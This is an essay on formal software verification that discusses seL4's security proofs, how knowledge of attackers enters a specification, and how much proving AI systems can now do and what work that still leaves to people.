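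Real statements usually overlap. If the two halves share 200 definitions, each has a size of 500 and the total rises to 17,400 lines. If they share 400, each has a size of 600 and the total is 26,100 lines, which is more than the undivided proof. These totals are somewhat too high because the formula counts lemmas about the shared definitions in both halves, and a sensible team would prove those once. But they leave out the extra proof that the two halves work together. Splitting may gain little for software as tightly connected as seL4.

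AWS proved each module of the Nitro Isolation Engine independently and then combined the results. VCC takes this approach furthest by treating every C function as a module. Each piece is then small enough for an automatic solver, but somebody has to write a contract for it. Splitting a system therefore reduces the proof but adds to the auxiliary specification, which largely explains the specification bottleneck in PikeOS. Under the proposed division of labour, this is worthwhile provided that the machine writes the contracts.

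The curve is a poor guide to the effort a new project will take. The idealised size depends on which definitions the proof uses, and these are known only once the proof is finished, too late for a forecast. The curves also differ widely between projects. The main theorem about seL4's invariants has an idealised size of 949 and took 32,214 lines to prove. The theorem about access rights is slightly larger, at 1,083, but took only 8,116 lines because its proof could use the invariants without proving them again. In the smallest project, which verified a program that solves a standard kind of logic puzzle, a statement of size 57 took 21,788 lines.

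The 15,018 lemmas are also not independent evidence. The proof of a large lemma includes the proofs of the smaller ones beneath it, so many of the points on the curve count the same lines. All six projects used Isabelle, and nobody has shown that the same law holds for automatic solvers. Matichuk also points out that no universal rule could exist. Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be turned into a question about a very short program, takes one line to state but went unproved for over 350 years.

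Still, the law is plausible for software like seL4, where each property has to hold across the whole program. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues found in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing* that specifications also lengthen in proportion to code. Matichuk therefore infers that a similar system of 100,000 lines, about ten times the size of seL4, would need tens of millions of lines of proof. Its specification would be only about ten times as long as seL4's. If that is right, the case for handing the proof to a machine gets stronger as systems grow, at least for systems that can't be split.

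### Software with no short specification

The case for having humans write specifications and machines write proofs is weakest for software whose specification is about as long as its code. The smaller of Heiser's unnamed Rust systems has 600 lines of specification for 500 lines of code. Tokeneer's Z specification has about 2,000 lines, and the {log} prototype has 2,600.

A sorting routine has a short specification because many complicated methods produce the same simple result. Tokeneer's rules can't be summarised that way. The specification has to state what happens when a token is out of date, when a fingerprint doesn't match, or when the door stays open too long, and each rule takes about as much text there as in the program. Tax calculations and insurance rules are probably similar. If a machine writes the code and the proof for such a system, people still have to write roughly as much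 as they would have without it, in a less familiar language. They get a guarantee that the code follows the specified rules, but a rule that somebody misunderstood will be wrong in both the specification and the code.

When verified code replaces existing software, engineers must also find out what the old software does, and a line count of the specification doesn't measure that work. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how engineers used Dafny to rebuild the AWS authorisation engine, which reads customers' policies and decides whether to allow each request. The specification had to match what the old engine actually did, because customers' policies already depended on that behaviour. The engineers tested for this match throughout development, and before deployment they had compared the two engines on 10¹⁵ samples from real use.

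One remedy is to write an executable specification. Few people both understand the problem and read Z fluently, so Cristiá and Rossi suggest running the {log} prototype in front of the customer, who can then try an expired token and see whether the door stays shut.

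## Where knowledge of attackers enters a specification

The proposed division of labour works best if people can put everything that matters about attackers into the specification before the proving starts. The security proofs for seL4 are a good test, because the team described its attacker explicitly and reported what it learned as it worked. The team put its knowledge of attackers into the model of what user programs can do, the security property, the policy for a particular system, and the list of assumptions. Much of that knowledge was there from the start, but the team did not discover some ways of leaking information until it was working on the proof.

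The 2009 functional correctness proof could not have revealed those leaks. Murray and Sewell point out in *Above and beyond* that it did not rule out an insecure abstract specification. Klein, Murray and colleagues complained in *Provable Security* that even after this proof, no operating system implementation had a security proof.

### Users who may do anything

A kernel has to withstand whatever programs run on it. In the model behind the 2009 seL4 proof, a step by a user program can change any memory open to user programs, in any way. Klein and colleagues note that this covers benign, buggy and malicious behaviour alike. Because the kernel's guarantees must hold after every possible step, the specification needs no assumptions about an attacker's motives or skill.

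The later proof of secrecy has a fuller threat model. It concerns partitions, the groups of programs, memory and kernel objects that the kernel keeps apart. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, assumed that all user programs are malicious and work together. The attacker knows the code and configuration of the whole system, lacks only the private data of other partitions, and may run any instructions and try any kernel call. They also assumed that the machine is physically secure, with a single processor and trustworthy hardware.

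None of this requires any psychology. In the mathematics, "malicious" simply becomes "for every sequence of steps".

The model still contains some knowledge about attackers, because it specifies what they can observe. The 2009 version was not detailed enough to prove secrecy, because it did not describe how the kernel's control of memory limits each program. The team therefore tied a program's steps to the memory that the kernel makes available to it. They also assumed that a program's next step depends only on its registers and the memory it can read. A program with another source of information, such as a precise clock, would violate that assumption. So the attacker can do anything with the available information, but whoever writes the specification has to know enough about attacks to list the possible sources of information.

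### Who may change what

Integrity, the simpler of the two main security properties, means that no program can change data without authorisation. To state this precisely, the team needed a policy, which is a diagram of a system's components with arrows for rights such as reading, writing and sending messages. One component in the diagram may stand for thousands of kernel objects.

*seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, uses the example of a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks with different levels of secrecy. No information may pass between the networks. The device's router is a complete copy of Linux, far too large to verify. When the user switches networks, a small program called the router manager destroys the router and starts a new one with access only to the other network. A router that served both networks in turn could carry data from one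 to the other, so whoever designed this policy was clearly thinking about attackers.

The kernel's theorem applies to many different policies. The people who build a particular system decide which components to distrust, and they can do this without reading the kernel's code or proofs. But a policy has to meet some conditions before the theorem applies to a component:

- The component must not have complete control over another one, because the separation between them would then be meaningless.
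- It must have full rights over itself.
- Components must not be able to pass capabilities to each other.

The ban on passing capabilities exists because, in seL4, a sender who puts a capability into a receiver's storage may later be able to take it away, which would give the sender a new power over the receiver. Sewell and colleagues thought the kernel might allow a safe version, but they knew of no use that would justify the extra complexity.

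The router manager does not meet the conditions, because it needs access to every network. The integrity theorem therefore does not cover its actions, and somebody has to verify its code separately.

The property "no unauthorised changes" needs careful wording. Suppose thread B is waiting for a message on a channel, and thread A's only right over B is to send on that channel. When A sends the message, the kernel changes B's state from blocked to running. This change is legitimate, so the property has to allow it. The team listed the changes that each right permits. For example, a right to write to a page of memory permits changes to that page, while a right to read permits none.

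The result consists of two theorems about a kernel call that leads from state s to state s′, where the rights in s do not exceed those in policy p. Authority confinement means that the rights in s′ do not exceed those in p either. Integrity means that p allows the current program to make every change between s and s′. Because s′ still conforms to the policy, the theorems also apply to the next call, and so to any number of calls by components that meet the conditions.

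Proving both theorems took 7.4 person-months and 10,500 lines, including the definitions. This was much less effort than the 11 person-years for functional correctness, mainly because the team could prove the theorems about the abstract specification and rely on refinement to carry them down to the C code. For example, the abstract specification records which capability came from which as a tree, so a program that rearranges its own capabilities affects only its own part. In the C code the record is a linked list, and the same update may also change pointers in neighbouring entries that belong to other programs. Klein and colleagues estimate that a proof on the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

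Sewell and colleagues found no integrity violations in seL4. They did not have to change the specification or the code. The seL4 project reports that no integrity defects have appeared in the verified code since then.

The team took some time to find a property they could prove. They had tried twice to show that seL4 follows a classic textbook model of access rights, and failed because a single seL4 call does the work of several steps in that model and can violate the conditions on those steps partway through. An earlier proof had also uncovered a few access violations in the specification itself, involving odd rights that nobody had examined closely, such as read-only access to a thread. The team removed them. But by the time the integrity proof began, people had written down the information about attackers that it required.

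### A correct program that leaks a secret

Secrecy is harder to specify. Suppose one component owns a variable v1 and another owns a secret, v2, and each variable is either 0 or 1. The functional specification requires the program to set v1 to 0 or 1 and leaves the choice open. Klein and colleagues give this program as an example:

`if (v2) v1 = 0; else v1 = 1;`

The program sets v1 to 1 − v2, where v2 is a secret that is either 0 or 1. The specification allows either value for v1, so the program refines it, and a proof checker would rightly accept a proof of this. But anyone who can read v1 can work out the secret by computing 1 − v1.

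A program that always sets v1 to 0 meets the same specification and reveals nothing. The specification allows both programs because refinement applies to each run separately. A run that starts with v2 = 0 and ends with v1 = 1 is fine, and so is a run that starts with v2 = 1 and ends with v1 = 0. The leak shows up only when somebody compares the two runs. Testing for secrecy means changing the secret, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether an outsider could notice.

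The abstract specification of seL4 had the same weakness, because it lets the scheduler switch to any ready thread. *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2012) describes a scheduler that decides whether to run a public thread by checking whether a secret one is ready. Each of its choices would satisfy the specification, but a program in the secret partition could send signals by being ready at some times and not at others, and the public thread could read them from when it gets to run.

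That specification described the scheduler's function correctly but left open a choice that matters only to someone watching from another partition.

### How the team proved secrecy

The team's definition of secrecy, which it calls confidentiality, is a version of noninterference, an idea from 1982. It starts from a second diagram, derived mechanically from the access policy, that shows where information may flow. For example, if one partition may write to memory that another can read, information may flow from the writer to the reader. Information may also flow from the scheduler to every partition, since any partition can tell when it is running. None may flow from a partition to the scheduler, because the scheduler could then pass it on to all the others.

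Permission to send information doesn't automatically extend along a chain. A policy may let a secret partition send to an encryption program, and let that program send to a public network, without letting the partition send to the network directly.

The proof compares two states, s and t, that the system could reach. Let P be the partition whose view matters and Q the one that is running. The two states must meet these conditions:

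- P cannot tell s from t.
- The scheduler's data are the same in both.
- If information may flow from Q to P, then Q cannot tell s from t either.

Everything else may differ. The system takes one step from s to s′ and one from t to t′, and the team has to show that P cannot distinguish s′ from t′. If this holds for every such pair and every step, it also holds for runs of any length.

The leaky program fails this test. Let s and t be identical except that v2 is 0 in s and 1 in t, and let P be the partition that owns v1. Before the step, s and t are indistinguishable to P, but afterwards v1 is 1 in s′ and 0 in t′.

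The loose specification also fails, because even if s and t are the same state, one step may set v1 to 0 and the other to 1, and the difference is visible to P. The definition therefore rejects any specification that leaves open a choice whose outcome could be visible to a partition. This strictness lets the team prove secrecy for the specification and conclude that it holds for the C code.

By 2012 Murray and colleagues had proved the property for 98% of the functions in the abstract specification in under 15 person-months. They reported that the rest were "too abstract to allow correct reasoning about confidentiality". The team replaced the choices the specification had left open with placeholders that can be filled in two ways. One way restores the original specification, which is easier to use for other proofs and allows different schedulers. The other fixes each visible choice by describing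 abstractly how the executable specification makes it.

Klein and colleagues recorded the effort week by week:

| Work | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Integrity and authority confinement | 7.4 |
| Confidentiality: new scheduler | 1.8 |
| Confidentiality: making the specification deterministic and repairing earlier proofs | 18.5 |
| Confidentiality: the proofs themselves | 20.4 |
| Confidentiality: total | 40.7 |

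The new scheduler gives each partition a fixed turn, and priorities matter only among threads within the same partition.

The proofs were easiest where no information may flow from Q to P, because the integrity theorem already shows that Q cannot change anything P can see. Most of the work went into the cases where information may flow. For instance, when one partition sends another a message without waiting for a reply, the kernel has to check the state of the channel, which the sender must not learn. The team went through every possible channel state and showed that the sender would see the same result each time.

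These figures replaced an earlier estimate of 51 person-months, so rough records can easily be off by a quarter. They also don't show how much of the 18.5 person-months was spent rewriting the specification and how much was spent repairing proofs. If all of it counted as specification, the ratio of specification to proof would be almost 1:1, compared with 1:33 for functional correctness. Specification must have taken only part of that time, since repairing proofs is a large job.

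A machine might also have done some of the rewriting, because the final theorem is about the C code and the executable specification already contained the choices to be copied. People would still have had to agree on what each partition can see, which the team defined using the data in the abstract specification. That definition is a requirement because it determines what counts as a leak. The rule for making each choice is closer to auxiliary specification.

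### What the theorem takes for granted

Some assumptions are part of the secrecy theorem itself. The system must start in a state that conforms to the policy, with every interrupt switched off except the timer's, and no partition may be able to destroy a channel it shares with another. Whoever sets up the system can check these conditions. To help meet the first condition, the team also designed a program that sets up a system from a written description, and proved the design correct.

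Other assumptions are outside the theorem, where a reader can easily miss them. One is that no device writes directly to memory, since such writes would bypass the kernel's controls. Another is that partitions may know the schedule and notice time passing, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that one partition's existence is hidden from another.

The largest omission is precise timing, which none of the formal models include. In the 2013 version of the kernel, a partition could make a system call just before its turn ended. The kernel ignores interrupts for most of a call, so the next partition would start late. If that partition could measure the delay, the first could send it a message by delaying some turns and not others.

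One remedy is to refuse kernel calls near the end of each turn, for as long as the kernel might go without checking for interrupts. In tests reported in 2014, the longest such delay during a system call was 81 microseconds, but the team could guarantee only a maximum of 436. Refusing calls for that long reduces performance, and the team thought the right balance depended on where people used the system.

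Caches, the small, fast memories where processors keep recent data, cause a similar problem. One partition's activity affects what is in the cache and therefore how fast the next partition runs. The kernel could empty the cache at every switch or divide it between partitions, but this too may slow the system down.

The theorem can also miss leaks through hardware that the model omits. In their 2013 paper, Murray and colleagues imagine moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads or clears. One partition could use them to pass data to the next, and the proof might still succeed. If the kernel did read those registers and their contents affected what a partition could observe, the proof would fail. Attempting a proof of this kind can therefore reveal a leak that nobody anticipated, provided the leaked information affects the kernel's own behaviour.

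### What people knew and what the proof uncovered

Some of the channels were known before the proof began, but others surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years.

| Channel | When the team recognised it | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduler's choices depend on other partitions | Before the proof | Wrote a scheduler with fixed turns |
| Messages that make the sender wait also carry information back to the sender | Before the proof | Treated them as two-way channels in the policy |
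| Deleting a capability has effects that depend on other partitions | Early in the proof | Required a spare copy of every shared capability |
| The kernel doesn't separate one partition's interrupts from another's | During the proof | Required all interrupts except the timer's to be off |
| Some visible choices depend on data missing from the abstract specification | During the proof | Added detail to the specification |
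| Timing and caches | Before the proof | Left them to other methods |

The deletion channel arises because seL4 destroys an object when the last capability to it disappears. Suppose two partitions hold capabilities to the same object and one deletes its own. The kernel's next step depends on whether the other partition still has its capability, so the deleting partition might be able to find out. Nobody had explicitly considered this before. The team required a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, kept where no partition can reach it. This prevents any partition from deleting the last copy, but it also makes channels between partitions permanent.

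Someone could find this channel without imagining an attacker, by trying to prove secrecy for the delete operation. They would compare two states that look the same to a partition and find that the states might look different after the deletion. This matters because the definition of secrecy already treats any visible difference as a leak, whether or not anyone knows how to exploit it.

The seL4 record therefore supports a weaker version of the premise. People did not write everything down first, because they didn't know every way their kernel could leak information. But what they learned during the proof was the kind of knowledge a prover could find without understanding attackers.

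To close the leak, the team could have rewritten how seL4 handles interrupts. They chose to restrict the use of interrupts instead, partly because device drivers in similar kernels already check for new data themselves. That decision depended on knowing how people build such systems. A prover that could set its own condition might have banned deletion altogether. This would also have closed the deletion channel, but it would have made the kernel much less useful.

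By contrast, no attempt at this proof could have revealed the timing channels, because the model has no precise clock to show a difference. The team knew about them from experience with real attacks and hardware, and the theorem would have looked the same without that knowledge.

### A login that depends on people

Allowing any behaviour works for a kernel because its users are programs, and the kernel can limit what they do. It works less well when a system's security depends on a person's judgement.

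Suppose a login procedure is required to open an account only when someone enters its password, and a prover shows that the code meets this requirement. An attacker then sends the account's owner a link to a copy of the login page. The owner types in the password, and the attacker uses it on the real page. The code still meets its specification when it opens the account, because the attacker has entered the right password.

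If the specification allows the owner to do anything, as the seL4 model does with user programs, then the owner may enter the password on an attacker's false page. The strongest theorem that can be proved is then that attackers stay out unless they obtain or guess the password, which is true but does not rule out this attack. If the specification instead assumes that the owner never enters the password on a false page, the theorem does rule out the attack, but the assumption is false for many people.

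A more useful specification has to describe when people are fooled. It might assume that the owner enters the password on any page that meets some condition C, such as showing the bank's logo and opening from a message that appears to come from the bank. Somebody would have to study how people behave to find the right C. It would differ from person to person, and attackers would keep looking for tricks that it leaves out.

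To a prover, C is just another formula. But if the theorem is false, a counterexample is a false page that meets C, which is in effect a design for deceiving the owner. This makes the login a much harder case for a mind-restricted prover than the seL4 proofs, even if reading the specification would teach it nothing about minds.

Engineers can sometimes design a system so that its security doesn't depend on the person's judgement. A security key, a small device, answers a login request with a signature tied to the website's address. A copied page has a different address, so the signature it receives is useless on the real site. The specification can again allow the owner to click any link and type anything into any page.

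But people lose their keys, and the bank then needs a way to let them back in. If that involves a phone call, an attacker can pretend to be the owner. The specification then needs an assumption about how often staff will believe an impostor.

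## How much proving AI does now and how much work that leaves to people

A faster prover does not reduce the time people need to find out how often a bank's staff will believe an impostor. How much time the division of labour saves people therefore depends on how much proving a machine can do and how much other work there is.

AI has quickly become better at proving. In 2024, the best model in a test on seL4's lemmas proved about a quarter of them. By October 2026, Claude had proved that test programs for 123 open-source libraries cannot crash on any input below a size limit. As proving takes people less effort, the other work limits how much they can save. If proving had taken no effort, verifying seL4's functional correctness would have taken a thirty-fourth of the effort it did, but verifying secrecy might still have taken half.

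### Proving seL4's lemmas again

A simple way to test an AI prover on real software is to take a lemma that people have already proved, remove the proof and ask for a new one. *Selene* (Zhang, Lu and Duan, 2024) collected 5,464 lemmas from the seL4 project and tested models on 340 of them. It left out any lemma whose proof was longer than 20 lines, and more than a third of the collected lemmas had one-line proofs.

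Checking one answer inside the full project could take tens of minutes. The team therefore moved each lemma into its own small project and verified its dependencies in advance, so a check usually took a few minutes or even seconds. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best average success rate, at 27%.

Two years later, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model for the same job in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*. They started from an open model with seven billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own computers. They split existing seL4 proofs into about 200,000 steps and had a model explain what each step did and what it left to prove. AutoReal-Prover, the model trained on these explained steps, writes a whole proof in one go without consulting Isabelle along the way.

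The seL4 project divides its proofs into ten categories and lists the most important files in each. The model tried to prove all 660 theorems in one file from each category, usually the first listed. None of these theorems was in its training data. A theorem counted as proved if Isabelle accepted at least one of up to 256 attempts. The model proved 341 theorems, or 52%.

| Part of the seL4 proofs | Theorems | Proved | Share |
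|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 233 | 101 | 43% |
| Reasoning about capDL systems | 123 | 89 | 72% |
| Invariants of the abstract specification | 105 | 57 | 54% |
| Access control | 84 | 47 | 56% |
| Design proof | 55 | 26 | 47% |
| Code proof | 46 | 13 | 28% |
| Four smaller categories | 14 | 8 | 57% |

The model proved 37% of the theorems with five attempts at each and 50% with 128, so more attempts would probably have added little. Its training evidently carried over to other people's proofs, since it also proved 54% of 451 theorems from three cryptography projects outside seL4.

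Proving half of the theorems is much less than doing half of the work. The 341 successful proofs have 670 steps in total, or about two each. The model also received a lot of help. For example, one theorem states that every capability returned by a certain kernel lookup function has an entry in a capability table. The model received the function's definition and a lemma about going through a list item by item, because the human proof had used both. It then had to unfold the definition and apply the lemma.

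On the file of invariants, the trained model proved 57 of 105 theorems with this help and 24 without it. In the original project, people had to think of the lemmas and prove them first, which was a large part of the work on seL4.

The model also explains each step in English. Zhang and colleagues checked all 670 explanations and found 94 that were wrong, although Isabelle had accepted every proof. Most of the errors were harmless nonsense attached to the command that ends a proof. Still, anyone who relies on an explanation instead of the theorem is relying on text that Isabelle does not check.

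### Programs that pass their tests but have no proof

An AI that writes new software has no human proof to draw on. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, measured how often a model could prove its own code correct on Verina and VeriBench, two sets of small programming tasks in Lean. Each task supplies a formal specification of one function, and the model writes the function.

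If the function passes the task's tests, the model has up to 50 attempts to prove that the function meets the specification, and it receives Lean's error message after each failure. If all 50 fail, it has another 50 to prove the opposite by finding an input on which the function gives a wrong answer.

| Tasks and model | Tasks | Passed the tests | Proved correct | Proved, as a share of those that passed |
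|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina, Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 142 | 29 | 20% |
| Verina, GPT-5.1 | 189 | 136 | 35 | 26% |
| VeriBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 153 | 60 | 1 | 2% |
| VeriBench, GPT-5.1 | 153 | 44 | 1 | 2% |

Neither model proved any of its functions wrong. Most of the unproved functions may well be correct, since the tasks are simple and the models are strong, but the experiment doesn't show which are correct and which have errors the model failed to find. Most of this code passed the tests, but the models could not prove whether it worked in general.

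These results look very poor compared with what Claude did later in 2026. One reason is that the experiment limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and required a complete proof each time. A human prover can try a step, look at what remains to be proved, and set useful facts aside as lemmas. An AI agent that can run the proof assistant at any time can do the same.

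Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early example in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, completed many complex proof steps in Lean by itself. The agent still needed a "project manager" to guide it, and the author, who works on formal methods, had to fill that role.

### From single lemmas to a whole proof

By September 2026 agents could write a very large proof mostly without such guidance. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. A community of mathematicians had been working on the same task since 2024.

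Claude's agents worked on mathematics, not software, but their work shows that an AI can now both organise and prove lemmas. AutoReal-Prover received its lemmas from people. Claude's agents kept a plain-language description of every theorem they stated so that other agents could find and reuse it. However, they had Andrew Wiles's original proof to follow, and someone verifying a new program rarely has a published proof to start from.

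The project used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per intermediate theorem. Amrollahi and colleagues allowed almost exactly as many per function, with 50 attempts of 4,096 tokens each. The comparison is crude, because the project's model was stronger and some of the theorems must have been trivial, but it suggests that the earlier failures had more to do with how good the models were and how they had to work than with the amount of computing.

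People had little specification work to do because Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic used a program to confirm that Claude had proved exactly that statement. Software seldom comes with a specification that experts agreed on long ago.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest result on real software came a month later. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a joint project with the formal methods company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing.

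A fuzz test is a short program that passes its input, a string of bytes, to a library, for example as an image to open. A separate tool, the fuzzer, runs the test repeatedly with different bytes and watches for crashes. The project turned 239 of these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that the program's author wrote into the code).

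The difference between running a test and proving it is easy to calculate. If a fraction ε of inputs triggers a bug, then k random tests all miss it with probability

(1 − ε)^k.

Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of a bug that affects one input in 10,000. A thousand random tests have a 90% chance of missing it. Real fuzzers run far more tests than that and choose them more cleverly, but some bugs occur only on very specific inputs. The proof covers every possible input under 64 megabytes, a number of inputs with more than 150 million digits.

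Claude found bugs that had survived years of fuzzing. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the number at several hundred and mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. A program with such a bug cannot be proved crash-free, so Claude first wrote a fix and then proved the repaired version crash-free.

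*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total in its title, which is about 900 times the length of the seL4 proofs in 2009. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, and Rocq's small checker checked them. The proposed division of labour does not require people to read the proofs, which are too long for anyone to read in full.

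The specifications, on the other hand, took hardly any new writing. The people who wrote the fuzz tests had already chosen which parts of the library to call and which assertions to include, and a program then converted the tests into formal specifications. All 239 theorems share the requirement that nothing crash, so people had to formulate it only once.

This requirement also reflects knowledge about attackers, who often send a malicious file to cause a memory error that may let them take over the program opening it. The theorem covers every file below the limit, including any an attacker would design, much as the seL4 model covers every step a malicious program could take.

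But not crashing is a weak requirement, since a login check that accepts any password can meet it. A fuzz test with good assertions checks more, for instance that unpacking a compressed file gives back the original, but it covers only the properties its author thought to check.

People also had to supply, or at least accept, a description of the machine. The theorems cover single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, compiled for RISC-V processors, and they assume a mathematical model of how Linux responds. Many people run the same libraries on other processors and in programs with several threads, where the theorems don't apply. If the model of Linux is wrong about a call, a proof that depends on it may not hold for the real program. Anthropic is publishing parts of the trusted base and has invited others to check the work.

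*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that Zellic and V12 published about a complete Linux program, including the standard C library it uses. The program runs on x86, the family of processors in most PCs and servers, whose instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V. Zellic and V12 combined leading AI models with expert human guidance, and they aim to make the framework reusable so that later proofs need less of both.

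Both projects verify the compiled program instead of its source code. This removes the compiler from the trusted base and lets one model of the processor be used for programs in many languages. It also makes the proofs longer, because machine code contains so much detail. The extra length usually outweighed the benefits when people wrote proofs by hand, but if a machine writes them, it adds only computing time.

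The amount of human work the 123 libraries took is hard to estimate precisely. The project lasted a few weeks, and Anthropic lists 15 authors. If all 15 had worked full time for four weeks, that would be about 14 person-months, or half a working week per library. The true figure could be lower, because some of them surely had other work, or higher, because the project must have relied on tools that took time to build. By comparison, seL4's functional correctness proof took 11 person-years, but it established a far stronger property.

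### Proving more than the absence of crashes

Anthropic also reported two results about what software does, for which specifications were harder to obtain. In the first, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib compression follows RFC 1950, the public standard for the format. A program that leaves every file unchanged would satisfy the earlier zlib theorem in Lean, but it fails this requirement because an ordinary file isn't in the standard's format.

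The second result has no such standard to rely on. Claude generated a Rust interpreter for part of Python and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of how Python programs behave. In practice, Python programmers treat CPython, the most widely used interpreter, as the authority, so somebody had to check whether the formal description agreed with it.

The project compared the description with CPython on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and OpenNET reports that the results agreed for 99.95% of them. The remaining 850 or so programs turned out to be known special cases. A proof could not have replaced this comparison, because the description could only be checked against CPython's behaviour. AWS made a similar comparison when it rebuilt its authorisation engine.

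Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes another project, in which Claude generated even the theorem statements and key definitions for a new cryptographic protocol, using a paper about the protocol. Claude then wrote the proofs largely by itself. People supervised and still had to judge whether the statements matched the paper, which automating the proofs does not make easier.

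### The gain if proving cost nothing

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took. If a machine does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If the machine is so fast that p/s is practically zero, the total work shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 − p). For seL4's functional correctness, people spent 4 person-months on the abstract specification and 132 on the proofs, so p is 132/136, or 97%. Instant proving would have cut the work from 136 person-months to 4, a factor of 34.

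The other records for seL4 give much smaller gains. The last column of this table shows the gain if the machine did nine tenths of the proving and people did the rest.

| Work | Person-months in total | Left if proving is free | Gain | Gain with nine tenths of the proving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 136 | 4 | 34 | 7.9 |
| Whole original project, with design, code and tools | 272 | 32 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
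| Access rights in capDL | 24.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Confidentiality, with all specification changes and the scheduler left to people | 40.7 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The figure for confidentiality is a lower bound, because 18.5 of the 20.3 months left to people include proof repairs that a machine would have done. If the repairs took half of those 18.5 months, the gain rises to 3.7. If people had only needed to do the new scheduler, the gain would be almost 23, but they would at least have had to decide what each partition can see as well.

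The last column shows how much the gain depends on the prover doing all of the proving. For functional correctness, leaving a tenth of the proving to people removes more than three quarters of the possible gain. For capDL it removes only a fifth, because writing the model already takes so much of the time. AutoReal-Prover proved only 52% of the theorems. Even if those had accounted for 52% of the effort, it would only have halved the work on functional correctness.

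The step from AutoReal-Prover to Claude's work in autumn 2026 is more important than it looks from the success rates. Experts are scarce, and a prover that solves half of all lemmas still needs one at hand throughout. A prover that finishes the whole proof lets a team do without most or all of them.

Some jobs would gain little even if proving took people no time. Tokeneer's specification took at least about twice as long as its proofs, so eliminating the proof work would have made the two together at most 1.5 times as fast. Small optimisations to seL4 fall in between. Each day spent writing them requires two or three days of verification, so they would be three or four times as fast without it.

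These calculations assume that the remaining work stays the same, but it may well grow. When a machine finds hundreds of bugs, open-source maintainers with limited time have to decide whether to accept its fixes. Somebody also has to review extra conditions, such as the size limit in the Lean version of zlib. If proofs take days instead of years, people will have to make these decisions at a faster rate.

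Amdahl's law also assumes that the workload stays the same, and Kleppmann's forecast includes an economic argument that it won't. For most software, he writes, bugs cost less than the proof that would rule them out, and many of the costs fall on users instead of the developer, so a rational company doesn't verify it. If proving becomes free, a kernel like seL4 is worth verifying once its bugs would cost more than 4 person-months of work, down from 136.

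The 123 libraries are an example. Hardly anyone would have paid experts to prove by hand that a free library for reading XML files never crashes. Having the library verified at all is a more important change than the impressive ratio between the years those experts would have needed and Claude's work.

### Kleppmann's forecast a year later

When Kleppmann published the forecast on 8 December 2025, specialists still had to guide the AI through a proof. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write proofs about software like seL4. He expected the main obstacle to become cultural, because engineers would be slow to realise that formal methods had become practical.

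Proof automation has advanced faster than he expected when he allowed a few years for full automation. Nine months later, Claude had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean with little help, and the result on 123 libraries followed in October. The x86 project shows that experts are still needed, but they now seem to spend more of their time building the framework and less on individual proofs.

Culture has been less of an obstacle than he feared, at least as far as interest goes. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, points to a sharp rise in web searches about formal verification and to efforts to verify major applications from end to end. Gavran gives AI coding as the main cause, because engineers understand less of the code AI writes for them and want another reason to trust it, and because AI also makes verification easier. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification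 is Not Verifiable*, goes further, calling it hard to deny that AI has made formal verification mainstream. Searches and new companies show interest, but they don't show how much of the software in everyday use has a proof.

Kleppmann's most important claim for the division of labour was that the difficulty would move to the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think this has happened. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the part of the job that AI hasn't taken over, but they give a good example. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a Claude model to formalise part of Anthropic's software in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes, including fixes for race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which parallel tasks run.

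Tolmach and Klaus say the bugs were real, and object only to the idea that such a run shows the software to be correct. The model wrote its own description of the code in Lean and then reasoned about that description. If it finds a bug there, an engineer can check the actual code for it. If it finds none, the code may be correct, or the description may have left out the place where two tasks collide. A few lines of a good description are enough to find a bug, but a claim of correctness requires the whole description to be faithful and the list of properties to be complete.

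Tolmach and Klaus therefore count modelling among the new bottlenecks, along with the specification and the choice of assumptions. Kleppmann mentions only the specification in his forecast. The seL4 records support Tolmach and Klaus's broader list, since leaving precise timing out of the model limited what the secrecy theorem could cover. The projects that verify compiled programs need models of a processor and of Linux before they can prove anything.

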